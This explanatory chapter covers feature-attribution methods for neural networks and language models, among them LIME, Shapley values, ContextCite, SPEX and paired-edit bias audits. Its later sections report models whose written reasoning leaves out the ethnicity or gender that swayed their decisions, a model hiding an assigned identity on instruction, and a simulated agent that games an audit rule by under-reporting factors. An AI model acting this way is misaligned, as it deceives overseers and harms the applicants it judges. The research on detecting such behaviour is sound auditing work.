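Two runs of LIME on the same image use different random copies and can produce different explanations. Weighting the copies doesn't remove this randomness, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights. If most copies are far from the original and get little weight, a few close ones determine the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its formula. The limit of K parts makes the problem more visible, since two parts with nearly equal effects can replace each other on the list from run to run. Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree but doesn't make the answer more accurate, so it is better to repeat the analysis with several seeds and report the spread. More copies also help, but sampling error generally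 shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

For the same network, the answer also depends on how the analyst splits the input. In the either-or classifier example, suppose the superpixel program cuts the tag in two, so that the network can recognise it only when both halves are visible. The border's Shapley value rises from one half to two thirds, and the halves of the tag get one sixth each. If either half is enough to recognise the tag, each of the three parts gets one third, so the tag's total is two thirds. Some features don't correspond to any split. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of visible and hidden patches can explain that label.

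Most copies are also unlike anything in the training data, because they are full of grey holes. A generative network can fill the holes with realistic content, but the scores may then mean something different. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two meanings of "absent" for Shapley values. In the interventional version, the replacement for a hidden part does not depend on the visible parts, while in the conditional version it is whatever usually accompanies them. A generative network that fills a hole to suit its surroundings approximates the conditional version.

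The two versions agree only if the features are independent. For example, a classifier might output 1 if an image has a tag and 0 otherwise, ignoring the border. Half of the training images have both a tag and a border, and the other half have neither. For an image with both, the interventional scores are 0.5 for the tag and 0 for the border, which correctly describes the network. The conditional scores are 0.25 each. When only the border is visible, a good generator fills in a tag, because the two always occur together, and the border then gets credit for the tag's effect. Realistic copies can therefore be misleading about which features a network uses. Lundberg and Lee define their values in the conditional way, but KernelSHAP in practice assumes independent features, so it usually computes something closer to the interventional version.

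Different methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features identically. A developer can also build a model so that these methods don't reveal its faults.

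### The impossibility theorems

The properties that make Shapley values unique may not be the ones an engineer needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores from a family of methods can be no better than guessing for predicting what a network does when one feature changes.

Their setting is a test between two hypotheses. For instance, the analyst wants to know whether the output stays the same or changes when the tag becomes slightly brighter or darker, and the only evidence is the attribution scores. The theorem has three assumptions:

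- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on a baseline. Linear means that if the network simply adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.
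- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the analyst is asking about.
- The network could be any member of a class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The conclusion is an inequality:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

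Sensitivity is the probability that the analyst detects a response to the feature when there is one, and specificity is the probability that she finds none when there is none. Both are worst-case values over the networks in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "it responds" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

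The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, the brightness of the tag. Completeness fixes its score at f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Network A outputs 0.5 at every brightness, so the score is zero. Network B also outputs 0.5 at the present brightness, but its output rises steeply through that point. Its values further away bring its average to 0.5 as well, so its score is also zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, some network in the class has both. A zero score therefore doesn't show that the network ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the output.

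Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the problem isn't limited to these constructed networks. They show that for a very simple family of one-variable functions, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the functions under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets.

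The image result is less relevant to the hospital tag than it may seem, because each feature in those experiments was a single pixel. One pixel's score may be uninformative even where a whole region's score is useful. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features.

The theorem shows how little is guaranteed when an attribution method satisfies a small set of reasonable requirements. Shapley values satisfy them all, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can.

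The theorem doesn't cover several practical questions. If the model is linear, the usual methods describe it correctly. If the question concerns only infinitesimal changes, the gradient answers it by definition. LIME and occlusion are outside the theorem because they are not both complete and linear, although that doesn't prove that they work. The theorem also doesn't cover features that are either present or absent, such as the tag, because its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. Even then, the Shapley value is not the effect of removing the tag, as the either-or classifier shows. The engineer can measure that effect with two queries, one with the tag and one without.

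Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same thing in general: state the question precisely, then query the network directly. They prove that this works for the question of whether a feature matters within a distance δ of its present value. The analyst tries n random values in that range and reports a response if the output ever moves by more than ε. Specificity is then 1, and for a single feature:

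sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

L is the steepest slope that the network can have. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the bracket is 0.6, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. An analyst who already suspects the watermark can treat it as a single feature, which reduces the number of queries to a few again.

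Choosing larger parts can also help the attribution methods themselves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features.

### Which sentences of a prompt mattered

The same regression works on language models, whose input may be a question and several pages of text. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use it to find the sentences that led a model to make a particular statement. They delete about half the sentences at random, measure how probable the original statement still is, and repeat. They convert each probability p to log( p / (1 − p) ), which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit, and fit the formula with the lasso. Each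 sentence's coefficient is its score. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies of the text. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, because infinitely many formulas fit equally well. The lasso can, provided that nearly all of the true coefficients are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was typical, and in the Antarctica example only two sentences mattered much. The effect of deleting both was about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each one, which a linear formula handles well.

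The ContextCite experiments used two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. One measure was how far a statement's probability fell when the highest-scoring sentences were deleted. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights, gradients and deleting one sentence at a time. It also helps find hostile instructions planted in the text. When the model followed such an instruction, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

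The scores identify the sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, so a person checking the answer can see the mistake. But when two sentences give the same fact, a linear formula divides the credit between them, as with the tag and the border, and deleting the top-ranked sentence may change nothing.

### Interactions among many parts

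Scoring combinations of parts can reveal effects that scores for single parts miss. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

Earlier methods of this kind check every combination, and Kang and colleagues put their practical limit at about 20 parts. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, starts from the fact that any function of visible and hidden parts is a sum with one term for each combination T:

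f(S) = sum over all T of F(T) · (−1)^(number of parts that S and T share)

S is the set of visible parts. The coefficients F(T), a kind of Fourier transform, distinguish the two toy classifiers that Shapley values could not tell apart. The coefficients for the tag alone and the border alone are each −1/4 in both classifiers. The coefficient for the pair is −1/4 when either feature is enough and +1/4 when both are necessary.

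With 1,000 parts there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves only a few parts. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. Each large coefficient leaves a distinctive pattern of plus and minus signs across the masked outputs, and the code's decoding procedure uses that pattern to identify the parts involved.

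Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that:

| Task | Size of input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
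| Questions needing arithmetic or counting | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions across several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The SHAP column looks worse than it should, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the whole input, not to predict the outputs for random fragments. All the scores were measured on texts with about half of their words or sentences masked, which few people would give to a model. SPEX's advantage over LIME is large for short inputs but smaller for most of the longer ones.

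A better check is to change the input as the explanation suggests and see whether the model's answers improve. Kang and colleagues gave models a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A final sentence adds that pulling it may cause physical strain, which should make the right answer easier to find. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the final sentence negative scores, whereas the Shapley values were mixed. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

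SPEX needs far more queries than ContextCite. At the setting used for the table, it made about 27,600 queries for inputs of 37 to 92 parts and 43,000 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold with no loss in the quality of the explanations. The paper reports that important combinations usually contain smaller important combinations. In two tasks, when one part was removed from an important combination, the remaining parts were also listed as an important combination more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees, which are large sums of small branching rules, learn this structure easily. ProxySPEX therefore queries the language model on random masks, trains the trees to imitate it and extracts the coefficients from the trees.

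On four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 parts, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear formula. With more queries, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear formula had stopped. ProxySPEX can fail if a large combination of parts matters but none of the smaller combinations inside it do. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with artificial functions in which only sets of five parts had any effect.

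The results are also hard to read. A good approximation needed about 200 coefficients for a single input, each for a different combination of words, sentences or image patches. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that researchers still struggle to interpret such combinations. It also questions the comparison of SPEX's output with human judgements, because the annotators had only marked which pieces of text were relevant. Those marks can't show whether two pieces work together or substitute for each other.

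## Testing a suspected cause across many inputs

Attribution scores describe what a network does with one input. Someone who already suspects a particular feature, such as the hospital tag, usually wants to know whether it changes the network's decisions in general, in which direction and by how much. They can find out by making the same change to every input in a dataset and counting the decisions that flip.

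Each test case is a **paired edit**, two versions of one input that should differ in only one feature. If the network gives different decisions on them, they form a **discordant pair**. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score counted only flips towards the class that went with the tag. A fuller test counts flips in both directions, because almost any edit will flip some decisions each way.

### Counting the flips

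Suppose that a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loans, and an auditor suspects that a sentence about the applicant's religion affects the outcome. She takes 2,500 applications, makes one version of each with the sentence and one without, and runs them all through the model. These are invented results:

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 1,100 | 224 |
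| Rejected with the sentence | 131 | 1,045 |

The model approved 53.0% of the applications with the sentence and 49.2% without it. The effect size is the difference between these rates, 3.7 percentage points, which can also be calculated from the discordant pairs alone: (224 − 131) / 2,500.

The shift could still be luck, since the same application may get an approval on one run and a rejection on the next. If the sentence had no effect, some decisions would flip anyway, but each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how surprising the actual split would then be:

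z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (224 − 131) / √355 ≈ 4.9

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, and √(b + c) is the typical difference between the numbers of heads and tails in b + c fair coin tosses. A z this far from zero occurs by chance about once in a million tests.

The 2,145 pairs that agree don't enter the test, because a decision that is the same with and without the sentence favours neither direction. But the more such pairs there are, the smaller the effect size. If the same 355 flips had come from 25,000 pairs, z would still be 4.9, but the shift would be only 0.37 points.

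Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had compared 2,500 applications containing the sentence with 2,500 from other people, differences between the applicants would have added noise, and the same gap would have given a z of only about 2.6.

A single discordant pair proves very little, since running it again might give a different result. The test detects only a net shift. If the sentence helped 200 applicants and hurt 200 others, z would be zero. The auditor can run each application twice without changing it to see how many flips come from randomness alone.

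### Testing many features at once

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. This threshold works for testing one feature, but an auditor who tests 100 features that have no effect should expect about five false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 features, the threshold for each is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, or a z of about 3.5. The chance of any false alarm on the whole list is then at most 5%, but the test misses more real effects. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, a test at a threshold of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.1 points. At 0.001, the shift has to be 4.6 points for the same chance of detection.

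Checking the results before all the data are in creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance for a feature to pass the threshold by luck. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, from clinical trials, therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. After a fraction t of the data, the required z is roughly the final threshold divided by √t. With 100 features, it is 7.0 after a quarter of the data, 4.9 after half and 3.5 at the end. In the loan example, z would probably have been about 3.5 at the halfway point, so the test would have continued and the feature would have passed at the end.

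To stop a test for futility, the program simulates the rest of it from the results so far and drops a feature that has almost no chance of reaching significance. This can't add false positives, but it can miss a real effect that looks weak in the early results.

### Letting a language model propose the features

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combined these tools into an automatic search that needs only black-box access. They wanted to find features that shift a language model's decisions although the model's written reasoning doesn't give them as reasons. They used three tasks: deciding whom to interview for a technology job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to university (1,500 synthetic applications). The search works like this:

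1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 texts and proposes features that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so the results can't influence the proposals.
3. For each feature, o3 also writes an instruction for adding it and one for removing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to write the two versions of every input.
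4. Another model, GPT-5.2, rates up to 100 pairs per feature for how well they isolate it, from 1 to 5. A feature stays in only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. McNemar's test, with the Bonferroni and early-stopping rules, determines whether the shift is significant.
6. GPT-5-mini checks whether the reasoning cites the feature as a factor. The search discards a feature that the model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.

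o3 proposed 647 features across the three tasks. Removing duplicates left 556, and the quality check removed 235 of those, or 42%.

The researchers ran the search on seven models, all released in 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, and three from Google, namely Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3. It flagged 52 effects:

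| Favoured version | Task | Models affected | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Female | Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Female | Admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
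| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Flawless English | Loans | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |

Many of the 52 effects overlap. The search tested gender in hiring in six ways, for example by changing pronouns or first names, and counted each separately. Counting only one effect per theme, model and task reduces the total to 31.

Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race effects in hiring by hand, using the same résumés. They measured larger effects, of 6 to 12 points, and also found that the effects shrink when a model reasons before deciding. The effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality were new, but they didn't appear consistently across tasks. Spanish fluency had no significant effect on loan or admissions decisions in the models tested, and formality had none in hiring. English proficiency had a 21.5-point effect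 in hiring, but it appeared in the model's reasoning 79% of the time.

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence. They use "bias" descriptively, so a lender's preference for formally written applications counts as a bias whether or not it is wrong. They recommend investigating each finding further.

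### How solid the effects are

The average effect was 3.4 points. Of the 52 effects, 35 (67%) had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The other 17 had intervals that included zero, even though they had passed a much stricter test than that. This is probably because the intervals were calculated with the Agresti–Caffo formula, which is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. In the invented loan example, the interval is 2.3 to 5.2 points when the pairing is taken into account and about 1 to 6.5 when it is ignored. So probably more than 67% of the effects are real.

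The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are more likely to be slightly too high than too low, because a feature is more likely to pass their strict thresholds when chance exaggerates its effect. They describe the sizes as lower bounds because the thresholds remove borderline results, but removing those results shortens the list of features and doesn't make the listed sizes underestimates.

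One of their own checks also suggests caution about the features not on the list. They took nine hiring features, had the edits written afresh three times and ran each set on Gemma 3 12B without the usual filters. Across the three sets, each effect kept its direction and its size typically varied by 0.6 points. But the four features that earlier runs had flagged had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five unflagged ones, such as willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0. All nine effects were positive, so perhaps adding almost anything favourable to a résumé helps a little. Comparing each feature with an irrelevant addition would test this, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they compared swapped markers with swapped random patches.

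Repeated runs of the whole search gave similar but not identical results. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender effect every time, effects of English and formality four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity twice. No two runs found effects in opposite directions.

The results also depend on the task. Other researchers had reported strong demographic biases in Gemma 2 9B when it wrote debates and career advice. On loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues found that presenting the applicant as a woman raised approvals by 2.2 points (p = 0.003). That would have been significant in a single test, but they had tested 281 features, so the corrected threshold was 0.00018. The evidence was too weak to meet that threshold, but this doesn't rule out biases that can be found only by testing the network's internals.

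### Stated reasons and tested causes

In one loan application given to Claude Sonnet 4, a janitor with an income of $156,564 asked for money to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, citing an income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing the same income as strong. Neither response gave ethnicity as a reason. The shift for ethnicity was 6.0 points, and the model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped.

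The other published examples are similar. English proficiency appeared in the reasoning in 1.0% of such cases, formal tone in 2.4%, gender in 10.9%, Spanish in 11.8% and religion in 12.4%. Someone who read only the explanations would usually have missed the cause.

The search discards every feature that the reasoning often cites, so these low rates don't measure how often models disclose their reasons in general. Most of the features that affected decisions were cited. On the loan task, 99 features significantly shifted QwQ-32B's decisions, and the filter removed 96 of them because the model had cited them. Cited features could also have much larger effects than uncited ones. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one hiring test, and the reasoning cited it every time.

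Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B were built on the same base and had almost the same share of openly cited effects, even though only QwQ-32B had special training in reasoning, which might be expected to make its explanations more complete. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 104 openly cited effects out of 107, and each model had three hidden ones.

Deciding whether a text cites a feature as a reason takes judgement, and GPT-5-mini agreed with the human consensus in 84 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers also count a text as citing a feature when it denies that the feature mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background affected the decision anyway, Grok's explanation was false, but the search would still classify the effect as openly stated. Grok's short list of hidden effects is therefore weak evidence that its explanations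 are honest.

The researchers also tested the search on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour a feature and either hide or state that it was doing so. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. This is a useful check, but the researchers told the model *always* to approve or reject based on the feature, and a bias that strong is much easier to detect than a shift of three points.

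An instruction can be enough to make a model hide a cause of its answers. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. The model mentioned the assigned identity in its reasoning in 18 to 89% of cases, depending on the identity. When they also told it to conceal the identity, the mentions fell to zero, but the identity shifted its answers at least as much as before.

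Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the case for explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other models a question and the tested model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a second question that differed in at most two features. The predictors did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

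gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

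However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. In predictions of income, explanations were more often misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sensitive features (sex, race and age) had little effect.

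The two sets of results are compatible because an explanation can be a good guide to most of a model's decisions and still leave out a feature that changes a few of them. An auditor looking for a shift of three percentage points can't rely on explanations to reveal it.

### Edits that change too much

The main threat to all these tests is an edit that changes something besides the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to test whether models prefer longer résumés, but the longer versions added achievements and the shorter ones omitted entire job descriptions. A model that preferred the longer résumé might have been responding sensibly to better qualifications. In a test of school prestige, the edit replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which is also a lower qualification.

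The quality check removed both features, along with 65% of the hiring features overall. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand on a five-point scale, and 80% of these ratings were within one point of the check's automatic ratings. That is loose agreement, since a single point can decide whether a pair is acceptable.

Some of the published examples look confounded too. In the pair that illustrates formal tone, the casual applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal one wants to recharge and create lasting memories with his family. Only the formal version mentions a family, and a lender might well think better of a family holiday. In the Spanish example, the edit added experience of translating documents as well as knowledge of Spanish.

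A control with a similar edit can narrow down the cause. To test whether the Spanish effect was a preference for languages in general, the researchers also added fluent French, German or Mandarin to the résumés. In the first 200 pairs, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models. French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This pattern suggests that a language's association with an ethnic group matters, but none of the effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. QwQ-32B, the only model in which the main search had flagged Spanish, was not among the four.

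*RATE* (2024) describes another way to expose bad edits, applied to reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses. A language model rewrites each response to change, say, its sentiment, but this rewriter may also correct the grammar or change the tone. The method therefore uses a second rewrite to restore the original sentiment. The scores after both rewrites differed from the original scores, which shows that the edits had affected something else. It is fairer to compare the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten text than with the original, because both of those texts have been through the rewriter.

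Mayne and colleagues also object to single-feature edits, because they can miss effects that depend on two features together and can produce impossible cases, such as cancer patients with medically inconsistent features. They instead take pairs of cases from real datasets, which keeps the cases plausible. But when a pair differs in two features, a change in the answer can't be traced to one of them.

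### How the audit rule changes the verdict

Whether a feature counts as important depends partly on how the analyst tests it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions and rate from 0 to 1 how much each factor had influenced the answer. They then replaced each factor three times and recorded how often the answer changed. Using differently written replacements barely changed the average agreement between ratings and tests, but it noticeably changed the results for individual factors. Merging five factors into two raised the agreement score on one set of questions from 0.71 to 0.79, although the models' answers were the same.

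The meaning of a changed answer can depend on what else the edit changed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a question described a job interview in which Helen did badly at maths and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and rated gender as having had no influence, but changing the identities changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the edit swapped the two names, it also swapped who had done well, so an unbiased model should have changed its answer too.

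Their main concern is which factors to check when there isn't enough budget for all of them. Checking the ones that the model reports as important seems natural, but it rewards hiding them. Suppose that a model loses points for the squared gap between its rating and the test result. For a factor that truly changes the answer with probability Δ, tested n times, the expected loss from a rating p is:

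(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is noise, and it lowers the score of even an honest rating. If Δ is 0.5 and n is 3, an honest rating loses 0.083 on average each time someone checks it, while a model that rates every factor as zero loses nothing because its ratings are never checked.

The remedy is to choose some of the checks without looking at the ratings. If there are two factors, both with Δ = 0.5, rating them zero lowers the score by 0.333 per check, so rating truthfully scores better once more than a quarter of the checks are independent of the ratings. If Δ is 0.9 for both, about 4% is enough. In simulations based on the models' test results, an agent that maximised its score hid 37% of the factors when all the checks depended on the ratings. When 10% of the checks were independent, it rated about 98% of the factors truthfully.

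So far, this is a warning about how audits are designed, and there is little sign that models exploit such rules unprompted. When Zhang and colleagues listed the expected reward for each possible report, the models nearly always picked the report with the highest expected reward. They were much less reliable when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule.

### Searching for the smallest change that removes an output

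Paired edits start from a suspected feature, but an analyst can also start from an unwanted output and search the prompt for its cause. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, define a prompt counterfactual as a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the unwanted output below a chosen threshold. Removing only part of the set must not be enough to do this.

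The prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" shows why a threshold is necessary. GPT-2, an old language model, responded with both cheerful and gloomy stories, so a single story could not show the prompt's typical effect. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt 100 times and used a separate classifier to score each story's sentiment. The average score was negative. When they removed the word "horrible", it was positive, although some stories were still gloomy. Someone who wanted almost no gloomy stories would need a different threshold, and might get a different explanation or none.

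The algorithm replaces each word in turn with underscores, generates new outputs and records the score. If replacing a word brings the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation by itself. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations, until it has five explanations or has run for 60 seconds. For long prompts, it can mask whole sentences instead.

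In the main case study, two small models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged whether the stories leaned right. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, eight out of ten stories from each model leaned right. With OLMo, a model with one billion parameters, masking "Trump" reduced that number to zero, but masking "to" reduced it to one. The word "to" has no obvious political meaning, so the model may have reacted to a gap in the headline.

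Ten stories per word is also a small sample, and the method doesn't correct for the number of words tested. If a ten-word headline truly leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and no word makes a difference, there is still about an 84% chance that at least one word will appear to bring the share below half.

Goethals and colleagues were right to test their findings on new headlines. They took the 20 words most overrepresented in the explanations and picked 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories from these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. That difference might have come from the topics, but replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%, which is better evidence that the wording itself matters. The benefits were smaller in their other two case studies. In one, rewording the sentences the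 search had identified lowered the stories' negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, while rewording random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

The search can find only causes that are in the prompt. If a model's stories lean to the right whatever the headline is, no deletion will bring the score below the threshold and the search will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result suggests the bias lies in the model itself. The search can also find nothing because it reaches its 60-second limit.

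## What the analysis costs and why the effort varies

Any analysis that changes a network's inputs needs a budget, such as the 60-second limit on the search for prompt counterfactuals. The budget has to cover queries, sample size and human work. Queries are runs of the network on altered inputs, and they take computer time or, with a commercial model, money. Sample size is the number of different inputs an analyst must test before she can trust a general claim. Human work is mostly deciding what to change and checking the edits. The analyst can estimate the first two in advance, but the human work is much harder to predict.

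### Queries for a single input

The number of queries needed to explain one output varies enormously between methods:

| Method | Example | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Paired edit | One image with and without the tag | 2 |
| Occlusion | 64-by-64 square moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224 image | 442 |
| LIME | Common settings | 1,000–5,000 |
| Random masks (RISE) | 224-by-224 image | 4,000–8,000 |
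| KernelSHAP | 12 features, 1,500 copies, 40 fills for each copy | 60,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 12 parts, one fill | 4,096 |
| Exact Shapley values | 50 parts, one fill | 1.1 quadrillion |

Occlusion takes one query for each position of the patch, plus one for the untouched image. The table's example is the sliding square that Petsiuk and colleagues used for comparison. Exact Shapley values take 2^d queries for an input with d parts, so each extra part doubles the number. At a thousand queries per second, an image with 50 parts would take about 36,000 years.

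The KernelSHAP figures come from *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which fills in the hidden features of each copy with values from 40 real rows of data in turn and averages the outputs. One explanation took about 2.5 seconds, but the experiment had nine conditions and three repeats, so each row needed 27 explanations. At that rate, 10,000 rows would take nearly eight days.

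There is no agreed number of samples for the sampling methods. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 altered copies for both LIME and KernelSHAP, while *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks per image for RISE.

### What too small a budget does

With too few queries, an analyst may get no explanation at all. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) studied a network that recognises disturbances in a power grid's voltage. They divided each recording into 40 segments and gave LIME 128 altered copies of it, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. LIME's map was blank for 86 of the 150 recordings. KernelSHAP produced a map for every recording from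 the same number of copies, but its maps overlapped less with the true disturbances (0.60, where 1 is perfect) than those from occlusion (0.67), which needed only 74 queries.

The penalty may contribute as much to the blank maps as the budget does. With the usual form of the penalty and the strength of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues used, a segment visible in half of the copies keeps a nonzero score only if it changes the output by more than about 0.04. An effect that many segments share can therefore disappear completely from the map, however many copies the analyst makes.

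Ignoring the blank maps would make LIME look better than it is. In the 64 remaining LIME maps, 82% of the total score lay inside the disturbance, compared with 64% for occlusion on all 150 recordings. But on the same 64 recordings, occlusion reached 77%, which was not significantly different statistically from LIME's result.

More often, a small budget produces an explanation that changes from run to run. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, ran LIME repeatedly with 500 queries and compared the five highest-scoring features from each run. The average overlap between two runs ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 across their six datasets. An overlap of 0.67 means the two lists share four of their five features.

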